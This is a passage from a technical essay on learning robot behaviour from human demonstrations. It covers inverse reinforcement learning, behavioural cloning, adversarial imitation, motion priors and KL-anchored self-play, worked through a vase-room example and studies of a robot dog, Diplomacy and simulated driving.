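| Wrong pattern of mistakes, though people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | It has the right best policies but may rank others wrongly |
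| Assumes perfect choices from a person who makes mistakes | No guarantee |
| Wrong discount factor | No guarantee |
| Wrong model of how the environment responds | No guarantee |

The first row holds because a wrong β multiplies the whole inferred reward by a constant. A wrong β matters more when someone infers only the missing penalty and adds it to a written reward. With the penalty per step fixed at 1, assuming a β of 0.5 instead of 1 raises the inferred penalty for breaking the vase from 4.9 to 7.9. The robot still takes the right route in the original room, but elsewhere it will walk up to 7 extra steps to avoid breaking a vase when the true penalty is 5.

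The 2023 results require exactly the right ranking of policies or exactly the right best policies, so a tiny error in the reward counts the same as a disastrous one. The 2024 paper measures the gap between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. If the assumed discount factor or environment dynamics are wrong by any amount, the standard models cannot guarantee a gap below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large. A tiny error in the observed policy can also allow a gap of almost 1, and some error is normal because the learner sees only a sample of what the person does.

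The vase room is a simple example of the last result. With a vase penalty of 2.01 points, people take the detour on slightly more than half of their walks, and with a penalty of 1.99, on slightly less than half. The recordings look almost identical, but the two rewards rank the routes in opposite orders, so the gap between them is as large as possible. The scale doesn't account for how much is at stake, which here is only a hundredth of a point for the designer.

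The result about discounting depends on stranger rewards. Suppose a reward function gives 900 points for entering a corridor and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel, so an observer cannot tell from the behaviour of someone who discounts at that rate whether their reward function includes these two terms. If the robot then plans with 0.91, it loses 10 points on each visit to the corridor, as much as the goal is worth. With larger rewards and penalties, a smaller error in the discount factor would cause the same loss.

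Nobody's preferences look much like that, and both papers say that limiting the learner to plausible rewards could remove some of these failures. But the true reward must still be among those the learner considers, and it may not be if the designer forgot a feature. Skalse and Abate conclude that people should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and examine what it infers. Their theorems rule out guarantees but do not estimate how often the method fails in practice.

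### Doing without the true reward

One reply is that the robot needs a good policy and doesn't need to know anyone's true preferences. Abbeel and Ng make this point about their own algorithm, and Skalse and Abate accept it where the aim is only to imitate. Some evidence for it comes from a simulated 128-by-128 grid where 30 per cent of moves went astray. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, while copying the expert's action in each familiar state and acting at random elsewhere required far more.

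The reply works if the robot stays in the environment where people recorded the demonstrations and the features cover what matters. With the weights from the first example, which make a vase worth 14 steps, the robot behaves well in the original room. In a room where the detour adds 10 steps, it takes the detour, although the designer would rather lose the vase. A designer repairing an incomplete reward usually wants the robot to behave well in rooms without recorded demonstrations, where the accuracy of the reward matters.

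### Asking about neglected features

When demonstrations are ambiguous, a robot could ask for better ones. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup passes the laptop at various distances. The robot cannot tell whether the distance was unimportant or the person was too busy to control it.

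Their model gives each feature its own β, which represents how much attention the demonstrator paid to it:

P(τ) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

Here φᵢ(τ) is the amount of feature i along the trajectory τ, and θᵢ is how much the person cares about it. The demonstrations depend only on the product of βᵢ and θᵢ. If that product is close to zero, the person may not care about the feature or may not have been paying attention to it, and we cannot tell which from the demonstrations.

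The method identifies features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep the features they are attending to steady. It estimates how much variation to expect from simulated demonstrators who either pursue a feature or ignore it. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. To infer the reward, it uses the new demonstrations mainly for that feature and the original ones for the rest.

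In simulation, the robot received 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, followed by up to 5 more. Asking about the features that the method identified generally recovered the reward better than asking about random ones. The advantage was smallest for height above the table, because demonstrators who attended to the other three features often did well on height by accident.

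Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm. Before each set of demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed its current behaviour or named the neglected feature. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the inferred reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best trajectories. The inferred reward got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its behaviour, but improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature.

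These differences are statistically significant but small, and they do not come from the explanation alone. Only the explanation condition used the weighting of old and new demonstrations, because the robot told people what to focus on only in that condition. Without the weighting, the figure for explanations was −0.017, no better than the others. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the experiment did not test whether it could identify the feature from people's demonstrations.

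Naming a feature can also be ambiguous. When the robot said it was unsure about the distance to the laptop, some people moved the cup as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance, which left the cup closer to the laptop than before.

This method could fail to account for broken vases in two ways. If the vase is far from the route in every recording, the number of broken vases never varies, and the method may treat that as evidence that the demonstrator was paying careful attention to the vase. The robot also chooses its questions from a list of features that someone has to supply, so it can't ask about broken vases if the list omits them. In one simulation, Merker and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.2, remove irrelevant items such as a fork and an apple from a list of eight. They mention that language models can also write such lists, but they did not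 test whether one would include features the designer forgot.

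## Copying demonstrated behaviour, with and without a task reward

A robot that infers a reward from a list of features can't give weight to anything missing from the list. Copying people avoids this limitation because it needs no list. If every recording shows someone walking round a vase, the robot can learn to walk round it even though its designer never thought about vases. But the robot doesn't learn from copying why people took the detour, which causes problems when the room changes.

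### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's actions. The usual loss is

L(π) = − Σ ln π(a | s)

where the sum runs over every recorded state s and action a, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action in that state. Training lowers the loss by making the recorded actions as probable as possible.

Suppose 20 recorded walks reach the point where the detour leaves the direct route, and people take the detour in 19 of them. If the cloned policy takes the detour with probability p, its loss at that point is −19 ln p − ln(1 − p). This is 13.9 when p is 0.5, 3.97 when p is 0.95 and 4.80 when p is 0.99. The loss is lowest at 0.95, so the clone takes the direct route and breaks the vase on one walk in 20, as often as the people did.

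*Learning from Observation*, a survey by Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), explains that minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the clone. A penalty for leaving an anchor policy usually measures the divergence in the opposite order. With cloning's order, the loss is infinite if the clone gives zero probability to anything the demonstrators did, so the clone keeps some probability on every recorded action, including mistakes.

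Because cloning requires no trial and error, it is a cheap way to produce an anchor policy for later training.

### After the vase has gone

Suppose someone takes the vase away. A robot that has inferred a penalty of 1 point per step and 4.9 points for breaking the vase calculates that the direct route now scores 4 points and the detour 2, so it goes straight across. A clone has only learned which movement to make in each state. If its input is its position in the room, it keeps taking the detour, and it will walk into the vase if someone puts it there.

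Even if the clone has a camera, the recordings don't determine what it would do in a room without a vase. Every recording had a vase in it, so a clone that would go straight across an empty room and one that would still go round have the same loss. Which one training produces depends on the network and how it generalises. Recordings from rooms without a vase would help, but the designer would have to know that the vase mattered.

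The robot with the inferred reward has an advantage only if its inference is right. If it had concluded from the detours that the demonstrator enjoyed walking, it would keep making them too.

### Small errors over a long task

A clone's mistakes affect the inputs it sees next, unlike mistakes in ordinary supervised learning, because its action determines the next state. If the clone drifts off course, it may reach a state that no demonstrator visited, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. ALVINN, a self-driving van from 1988, had this problem because competent human drivers seldom stray from the road and so seldom show how to get back.

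Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can compound until the total loss grows with the square of the task's length. If the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits, and a single step can lose at most 1 point, then over T steps the clone loses at most T²ε more points than the demonstrator. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the extra loss does grow quadratically in some tasks.

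For example, suppose a robot follows a narrow path for 100 steps, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping off at each step, and loses 1 point for every step it spends off the path. On average, it loses 0.1 points if it can return at once and 4.9 points if it never returns. If the path is 200 steps long and the robot never returns, it loses 18.8 points on average, almost four times as much as on the shorter path.

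Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects examples in the states that the clone reaches:

1. Train a clone on the recordings.
2. Let the clone act, and note the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again and return to step 2.

If a policy errs with probability ε in the states it visits itself, its extra cost over a task of T steps is at most uTε. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If a single mistake ruins everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing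 game and at playing Super Mario Bros. However, the expert has to be available throughout and judge what they would do in situations they would never have got into.

For years, researchers took the quadratic growth as a reason to prefer methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning can do much better than this suggests. When a demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, they prove that cloning with the logarithmic loss above gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

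J(demonstrator) − J(clone) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) ÷ n

where J is the expected total reward, n is the number of recordings, R is the largest total reward available in the task, and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner could choose from. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula. If each step can earn up to 1 point, R equals the length, so the loss grows in proportion to the length instead of its square. If the total reward is fixed, as with 10 points for arriving, a longer task need not increase the loss at all.

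The proof considers whole trajectories rather than single steps. The clone and the demonstrator pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is in control. A disagreement can reduce the total reward by at most R. On the 100-step path, the chance of a disagreement is 9.5 per cent and R is 100, so the loss is at most 9.5 points. The logarithmic loss makes the clone match the probabilities of whole trajectories, and for a given number of recordings this limits the chance of a disagreement regardless of the task's length. The older bound still holds for any given ε, but in an example like the path, ε must be about half as large to stay within the new limit when the task is twice as long.

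The new bound requires that the set of policies the learner chooses from include the demonstrator's own and that the set's size not grow with the length of the task. A single network used at every step generally satisfies the second condition, and nearly all practical work uses one. If the learner uses a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth can return.

The requirement that the demonstrator never varies is harder to meet with recordings of people, who take the detour on some walks and not on others. Foster and colleagues prove that when demonstrators vary and every step earns a reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. Four times as many recordings may then only halve the loss.

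They also cloned experts that had trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The share of the available reward lost by cloning didn't grow as the tasks became longer. They accept that cloning can be unstable in practice and that consulting an expert may help, but argue that existing theory is too coarse to explain when.

### Copying the wrong cue

A clone can also match the recordings closely and still fail, because it relies on something that accompanied the demonstrator's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a clone that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light reliably predicts that the driver will still be braking in the next frame, so the clone learns to brake when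 the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only when the clone brakes, so a clone that waits for the light never starts braking. A clone that can't see the dashboard drives well.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause that makes the driver brake and turns the light on. A similar error could affect the vase robot if its input included its last movement. In the recordings, someone who has just stepped forwards or sideways usually steps the same way again. A clone that repeated its last movement would be right at most steps but would never begin the detour.

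Testing the clone on recordings held back from training doesn't reveal this error, because the false cue also works there. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study in which clones learned to drive in a realistic video game, some with a record of the car's recent path and some without. Perplexity measures error in predicting the held-out recordings, so lower is better.

| Input | Perplexity on held-out recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
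|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Omits recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The clone with more information predicted the driver's actions more accurately but drove worse. The collision figures vary a lot, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests. They added the previous action to the input in two control tasks and three Atari games. The clones with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to match the clones without it or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted held-out actions better but scored lower.

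The proposed remedy is to train a single network that can run with any subset of its inputs hidden, then search for which inputs to hide. One version of the search asks an expert about the states where the resulting policies disagree most. Another runs the policies and compares their total reward. On two simple control tasks, the second version found the true causes within tens of trial runs. Asking an expert was less effective and didn't help in the Atari games.

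Comparing total rewards reintroduces the problem of the incomplete reward. Suppose the written reward omits the vase, half the recordings come from rooms with a vase on the direct route, and people take the detour only in those rooms. A clone that responds to the vase earns 2 points in rooms with a vase and 4 in the others, so it averages 3. A clone that ignores the vase takes each route half the time in every room and also averages 3. A search based on total reward therefore can't favour the clone that avoids the vase.

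### A discriminator as the reward

*Adversarial imitation* also copies behaviour, but it lets the learner act during training and compares the results with the demonstrations. In the version introduced by Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, a second network called the *discriminator* makes this comparison. Training repeats four steps:

1. The learner acts under its current policy and stores the states and actions.
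2. The discriminator trains to tell these from the demonstrator's states and actions. Its output D(s, a) is close to 1 for behaviour typical of the learner and close to 0 for behaviour typical of the demonstrator.
3. The learner receives −ln D(s, a) as its reward, which is high when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the demonstrator's.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy slightly to earn more of this reward.

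The method borrows its structure from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones.

If each route in the vase room is treated as a single action, a learner might start by taking the direct route 88 per cent of the time while the demonstrators take it 5 per cent of the time. The best possible discriminator gives each route a score, D, equal to the learner's frequency divided by the sum of the learner's and demonstrators' frequencies. For the direct route, D is 0.88 ÷ 0.93, or 0.95, and the reward is 0.06. For the detour, D is 0.12 ÷ 1.07, or 0.11, and the reward is 2.19. The learner therefore shifts towards the detour. Once it takes the direct route 5 per cent of the time, both routes have a D of 0.5 and a reward of 0.69, and the policy stops changing.

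Training a discriminator to tell the learner from the demonstrator reduces the problem of forgotten features. Abbeel and Ng's method matches the demonstrator only on features that someone has listed, whereas a discriminator can use any difference in the states and actions. If the learner breaks vases and the demonstrator doesn't, the discriminator can learn to recognise a broken vase as a sign of the learner. This can happen even if nobody thought of vases, provided that the state records whether one is broken.

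Ho and Ermon derived the method from inverse reinforcement learning. They proved that inferring a reward from a very broad class and then training a policy on it amounts to matching how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action there. Adversarial imitation aims for that match directly, but it doesn't recover the demonstrator's reward function, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out. The discriminator's scores depend on what the learner is currently doing, and when the match is perfect they no longer favour one action over another. The robot therefore can't use a trained discriminator in a new room to decide whether a longer detour is worthwhile.

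Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. The demonstrators were policies trained on each task's true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 pairs of states and actions. The learners almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the demonstrator's performance. On the hardest task, controlling a simulated humanoid, they matched the demonstrator with every amount of data tested, while cloning never passed 60 per cent. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on a task called Reacher. It also required no practice, whereas the adversarial learners needed about as much practice as the demonstrators had needed to learn from the true reward.

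The evidence is mixed on whether that practice cures causal confusion. It might help because a learner that acts will reach states where a false cue fails. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, adversarial imitation overcame the misleading input on a simulated hopping robot after about 1,500 trial runs, but it did no better than chance on the Atari games. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) reports that adversarial imitation and the other standard methods failed when the researchers added a misleading variable. Their own method, which also plans ahead while acting, was much more robust.

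### Recordings without actions

*Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) adapts the discriminator to recordings that contain no actions, such as a film of a dog. The discriminator classifies *transitions*, which are pairs of successive states, instead of states and actions. The learner must discover which actions produce similar transitions.

Leaving out the actions also lets an agent learn from a demonstrator with a different body, up to a point. Burnwal and colleagues note that even two robots of the same make may respond differently because of a mechanical fault, a low battery, a heavier load or a more slippery floor. A slow robot can't reproduce the transitions of a fast one, however good its policy. Some methods therefore match only how often the demonstrator visits each state, not the transitions between states.

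### Adding a task reward

The methods so far copy the whole behaviour, including the demonstrator's goal. But a designer often wants a robot to do a task the demonstrator never did, while moving in a similar manner. *Adversarial motion priors* allow this by adding the discriminator's score to a task reward. Animators had used the method to make simulated characters perform tasks while moving like people. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a four-legged robot.

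The combined reward at step t is

rₜ = 0.35 × task rewardₜ + 0.65 × style rewardₜ

The task is to move at a commanded speed and turn at a commanded rate. The designer writes this part by hand:

task reward = wᵥ exp(−‖v̂ − v‖) + w_ω exp(−|ω̂ − ω|)

Here v̂ and v are the commanded and actual velocities, ω̂ and ω are the commanded and actual turning rates, and wᵥ and w_ω are weights. Each exponential is 1 when the robot matches the command exactly and falls towards 0 as the error grows. This reward doesn't specify how the robot should use its legs.

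The *style reward* supplies that part. The discriminator D looks at a transition from state s to state s′ and trains to output 1 if it comes from the recordings and −1 if it comes from the robot, the opposite direction from Ho and Ermon's. It minimises

E[ (D(s, s′) − 1)² ] over recorded transitions + E[ (D(s, s′) + 1)² ] over the robot's transitions

together with a term that keeps its output from changing too sharply near the recorded data, which makes training more stable. The style reward is then

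style reward = max[ 0, 1 − 0.25 × (D(s, s′) − 1)² ]

The reward is 1 for a transition that looks entirely like the recordings (D = 1), 0.75 for one with D = 0, and 0 for one that is plainly the robot's (D = −1).

### The robot dog

Escontrela and colleagues used recordings, 4.5 seconds long in total, of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot. They converted the dog's movements to fit the body of an A1 robot, then calculated the joint angles and speeds at each moment. They trained the robot in simulation, running 5,280 copies at once. Training took 16 hours on one graphics processor and provided the equivalent of about 4.2 years of experience. To prepare the robot for the real world, they varied the ground friction, the robot's weight and the strength of its motors, and gave it random pushes.

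The experiment compared three rewards: the task reward alone, the task reward plus the style reward from the dog, and a long hand-written reward from earlier work, with two terms for following commands and 13 for style. Most of the 13 style terms penalise things robots had done under simpler rewards, such as bouncing, tilting, jerky commands, large forces in the joints, hard footfalls and collisions. Each term has its own weight, ranging in size from 0.00000025 to 10.

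The measure of efficiency was the *cost of transport*, the mechanical power used divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed. The results below are from simulation.

| Reward | Measure | Command: 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Actual speed | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| | Cost of transport | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Task plus 13 style terms | Actual speed | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
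| | Cost of transport | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Task plus style from the dog | Actual speed | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| | Cost of transport | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The robot trained on the task reward alone followed the commands most accurately, but it did so by vibrating its legs against the ground at high speed, which exploited inaccuracies in the simulator. It used 5 to 13 times as much energy as the robot also trained to move like a dog, and its movements were too violent for Escontrela and colleagues to try on the real machine.

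The dog-style robot was slightly less accurate in its speed than the robot trained on the task reward alone. It was 0.06 metres per second too slow on average, while the other was about 0.02 too fast. The robot with the 13 hand-written terms was about 0.06 too fast and used 26 to 47 per cent more energy than the dog-style robot.

Vibrating earned only slightly more task reward than walking. The forward-speed term, calculated from average speeds and ignoring moment-to-moment errors, is 0.98 or 0.99 for vibrating and between 0.91 and 0.97 for the dog's style. The style reward therefore had very little task reward to outweigh, but the designer still had to choose its weight by hand.

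### A manner of moving

The recordings show a manner of moving, and the task reward supplies the goal. The dog wasn't following speed commands, and the recordings don't specify what the robot should do at any moment. Escontrela and colleagues report that the real robot followed commands for speeds and turns that aren't in the 4.5 seconds of recordings, including those for a route with sharp bends. A robot trained to reproduce a recorded sequence pose by pose would have had trouble with these commands, because following them requires departing from the recording.

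The robot also changed gait with speed, as animals do. When the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second, it switched from a pace to a canter. The reward had no term for gait or energy use. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the energy savings came from imitating the dog, whose ancestors evolved to move efficiently. If so, the recordings supplied a preference for efficiency that the designer had not written down, but only because the dog moved efficiently, and a robot trained on recordings of a lame dog would have learned to limp.

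The study doesn't show that rewards for walking have to come from recordings, because the 13 hand-written terms also stopped the vibrating. Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge that complex rewards like this had produced some of the best results in legged locomotion. They object that such rewards take expertise and long tuning, and often don't transfer to another robot or task. The comparison covers one robot and one hand-written reward, so a better-tuned reward might have closed the gap in energy use. Walking is also well suited to hand-written rewards, because the failures are few, physical and easy to see in a simulator, and engineers have met most of them before.

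A style reward can also leave things out, depending on what information the discriminator receives. In this study, it received the positions and speeds of the robot's own body but nothing about its surroundings. The robot could therefore trot into a vase and still receive a high style reward until the collision disturbed its stride. For the style reward to discourage this, the recordings would have to show a dog moving among vases, and the discriminator's input would have to include the vases as well as the robot's body.

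## Keeping a reward-trained policy close to human behaviour

A style reward judges how a robot moves. An anchor policy, fitted to demonstrations by behavioural cloning, can do a similar job for what the robot decides. The designer freezes it and trains a second policy to maximise

written reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ anchor)

where λ (lambda) is the number of points that each unit of divergence costs. The written reward still supplies the goal, and the anchor supplies a default that the policy leaves only when leaving pays.

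### The best policy under the penalty

For a single decision, the best policy has an exact formula. Let r(a) be the written reward for action a, q(a) the anchor's probability of taking it and p(a) the policy's. Training looks for the p that maximises

Σ p(a) r(a) − λ Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

Consider the policy

p*(a) = q(a) exp( r(a)/λ ) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = λ ln( p*(a)/q(a) ) + λ ln Z. Putting this in place of r(a) turns the objective into

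λ ln Z − λ KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term is the same for every p, and a KL divergence is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise, so the best policy is p*. This is the anchor with each probability multiplied by exp(r/λ) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. In a task with many decisions, r(a) also has to include the later rewards and penalties that the action leads to.

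In the vase room, the direct route earns 4 points and the detour earns 2. Suppose the anchor takes the detour 95 per cent of the time. When λ is 1, the detour has a weight of 0.95 × e² = 7.02 and the direct route has a weight of 0.05 × e⁴ = 2.73, so the policy takes the detour 72 per cent of the time. This rises to 87 per cent when λ is 2 and falls to 26 per cent when λ is 0.5.

No value of λ makes the robot avoid breaking the vase more than 95 per cent of the time. The people whose behaviour the anchor imitates had already weighed the two extra steps against the damage to the vase. The written reward penalises those steps again, so the robot breaks the vase more often than they did.

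The formula works much better when two actions earn the same written reward, because the exponentials then cancel and the policy copies the anchor's proportions however small λ is. A light penalty can then settle a tie, such as which side of the road to drive on. But when the detour gives up 2 points of reward, λ must be about 0.68 before the robot takes it half the time.

### Reversing the divergence

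Some researchers use KL(anchor ‖ policy) instead. Since the anchor is fixed, the only part of this that training can change is −Σ q(a) ln p(a). That is the behavioural cloning loss again, with the anchor's probabilities in place of recorded actions, and applied in the states the new policy reaches. For a single decision, the best policy is now

p(a) = λ q(a) ÷ ( c − r(a) )

where c is a constant, larger than any of the rewards, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ties still go to the anchor, but trades come out differently:

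| λ | Detour taken, KL(policy ‖ anchor) | Detour taken, KL(anchor ‖ policy) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 94% |
| 2 | 87% | 78% |
| 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 23% |
| 0.1 | Almost never | 5% |

Under the reversed penalty, KL(anchor ‖ policy), the policy must give some probability to everything the anchor does, as in cloning, so some detours remain even when λ is tiny. But this penalty does less to prevent behaviour the anchor never shows. If the anchor gives the direct route a probability of zero, KL(policy ‖ anchor) rules that route out, while KL(anchor ‖ policy) has no term for it and penalises only the reduced probability of detours. With λ at 1, the best policy under KL(anchor ‖ policy) then breaks the vase half the time. The difference is smaller in practice because a neural network seldom outputs an exact zero. Still, KL(policy ‖ anchor) looks like the safer choice for a designer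 whose main worry is behaviour that people never show.

### Conventions in Diplomacy

Much of the evidence for anchoring a policy to human behaviour comes from self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. Self-play works in chess without human data, because a strategy that beats strong copies tends to beat everyone. It is less reliable when players have to cooperate as well as compete, since the copies may settle on conventions that nobody else follows.

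Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) studies the version without messages between players. It reports that DORA, an earlier agent trained without human data, was superhuman at a two-player version but played the full game poorly with agents other than itself. In other earlier work, researchers took an algorithm for choosing moves and added a KL penalty for diverging from a policy that imitated human players. The resulting agent predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did and played substantially better.

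The agent that lost to strangers at Diplomacy had the right reward (winning) but didn't know how other people play. This fault differs somewhat from breaking a vase, where the reward left something out. The two faults are harder to separate in driving.

### Thirty minutes of driving

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) point out that cars trained by self-play have no prior reason to prefer one side of the road. Such cars may also drive closer together than people find comfortable, because each is dealing with copies of itself. The only reward in their experiments was 1 point for reaching a destination. An anchor fitted to 30 minutes of human driving cut the rate of collisions with replayed human traffic from 27.3 to 14.65 per cent in unfamiliar scenes. The simulator was slow, though, and they could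 train on only 200 scenes.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, applied the same idea on a far larger scale and varied the amount of human data. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, with no terms for lanes, speed, following distance or giving way.

Their recordings came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which consists of nine-second traffic scenes, so 200 scenes came to 30 minutes. They used only the path of the car that made each recording, which an expert drove, because its sensors tracked the other vehicles less accurately. They worked out the action that would have produced each change of position in the simulator, then fitted an anchor to these actions.

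The driving policy was trained from scratch for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The penalty was KL(anchor ‖ policy) with λ = 0.075. In the main test, the policy drove one car in each of 10,000 new scenes while everyone else followed their recorded paths. Because a replayed car may run into the back of the policy's car, the researchers separately counted *at-fault* collisions, in which the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it.

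| Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days, imitation only | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Anchoring the reward-trained policy to 30 minutes of human driving removed about two thirds of its at-fault collisions. SMART, a leading imitation model trained on the whole dataset, had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the anchored policy. When SMART was trained on only 30 minutes of data, its at-fault collision rate was 12.5 per cent.

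The collisions that remained were also milder. Cornelisse and colleagues measured severity by the change in a car's velocity at impact, a common stand-in for the risk of injury. The average change fell only from 2.10 to 1.78 metres per second, but the largest fell from 14.80 to 7.36. The share of collisions above 15 miles per hour, where serious injury becomes much more likely, dropped from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent.

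The written reward already penalised crashing, so the anchor can't have helped just by adding that penalty. Episode length is a better clue, averaging 38 steps (3.8 seconds) without the anchor and 64 steps (6.4 seconds) with it. The reward had no term for speed, but training used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a point was worth 0.68 after 38 steps and only 0.53 after 64. Practitioners usually choose the discount factor for other reasons, but here it gave the cars an unintended incentive to hurry, which the anchor partly offset. In the videos, the anchored cars kept longer gaps, yielded at junctions and avoided cutting in.

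### The less flattering results

Cars left the road more than twice as often with the 30-minute anchor as without it. This offset the fall in collisions, so the share of scenes completed with neither fault barely changed, from 96.7 to 96.8 per cent. In the 2024 study, departures from the road also rose, from 7.0 to 9.25 per cent. The data may be one cause. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drivers' own actions, rounded to the values the simulator allows, the car crossed a road edge in 1.2 per cent of scenes. A policy may pick up small position errors as well as courtesy from an anchor fitted to such recordings.

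Ten minutes of recorded human driving was too little. It lowered at-fault collisions to 1.4 per cent but raised collisions overall, and fewer cars finished cleanly than with no human data. Adding recordings beyond 30 minutes made no clear difference to the at-fault rate, given margins of error of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

The researchers also looked separately at the 200 scenes in which the recording car's path crossed the most other paths. In these scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 4.9 per cent without an anchor and 2.6 per cent with the 30-minute anchor. SMART, trained on all 52 days of data, had a rate of 2.7 per cent, so it was no longer at a disadvantage on collisions, but it completed far fewer scenes. When the other cars followed a rule-based driver model that slows down for the car ahead, the 30-minute anchor lowered the rate only from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent.

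The 30-minute figure also understates how much human data the method used. Each simulated car's starting point and goal came from a real journey, and the best policies used 50,000 such scenes. With only 10 scenes, the policy with the 30-minute anchor was at fault in 14 per cent of tests. Such data is cheaper to collect than full recordings of good driving, but it still has to come from people.

The policy was tested only in simulation, where it received exact positions instead of camera images and the other drivers were replayed and could not react to it. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open whether the results would carry over to real roads. The study is fairly good evidence that, in this simulator, a small anchor to human driving changes how a policy drives without anyone writing more reward terms.

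### How good the anchor has to be

On its own, the 30-minute anchor drove poorly, completing only 37 per cent of the replayed scenes cleanly, while the policy trained against it completed 97 per cent. The anchor only has to favour the right action where the written reward is nearly the same for every option, because elsewhere the reward can outweigh it.

In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) found something similar with the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(policy ‖ anchor). Their anchor was a large imitation model that saw the whole scene, while the policy saw only its own surroundings. They measured realism with a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated speeds, gaps and positions with recorded ones; higher scores are better. Self-play alone scored 0.710, and their method scored 0.741. With a much smaller anchor, which scored only 0.636 by itself, their method still scored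 0.732.

They also tried rewarding each action by the logarithm of its probability under the anchor, without the rest of the KL formula, but this did little for realism. KL(policy ‖ anchor) contains that same logarithm plus a term that favours variety, and without the second term the policy drifts towards the single most typical action. In the vase example, that would be an improvement. With λ at 1, the detour would score 2 + ln 0.95 = 1.95 and the direct route 4 + ln 0.05 = 1.00, so the robot would always take the detour, compared with 72 per cent of the time under the full penalty. The full penalty reproduces the variety in people's behaviour, including their lapses.

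Realism scores are an imperfect measure of driving quality. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, an anchor built from 30 minutes of data raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data did not raise it further. SMART scored highest, at 0.755, but collided more often. Chang and colleagues describe a scene in which the recorded car turned into a car park, while their simulated car legally drove straight on and received a lower score for doing so.

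### Driving without human data

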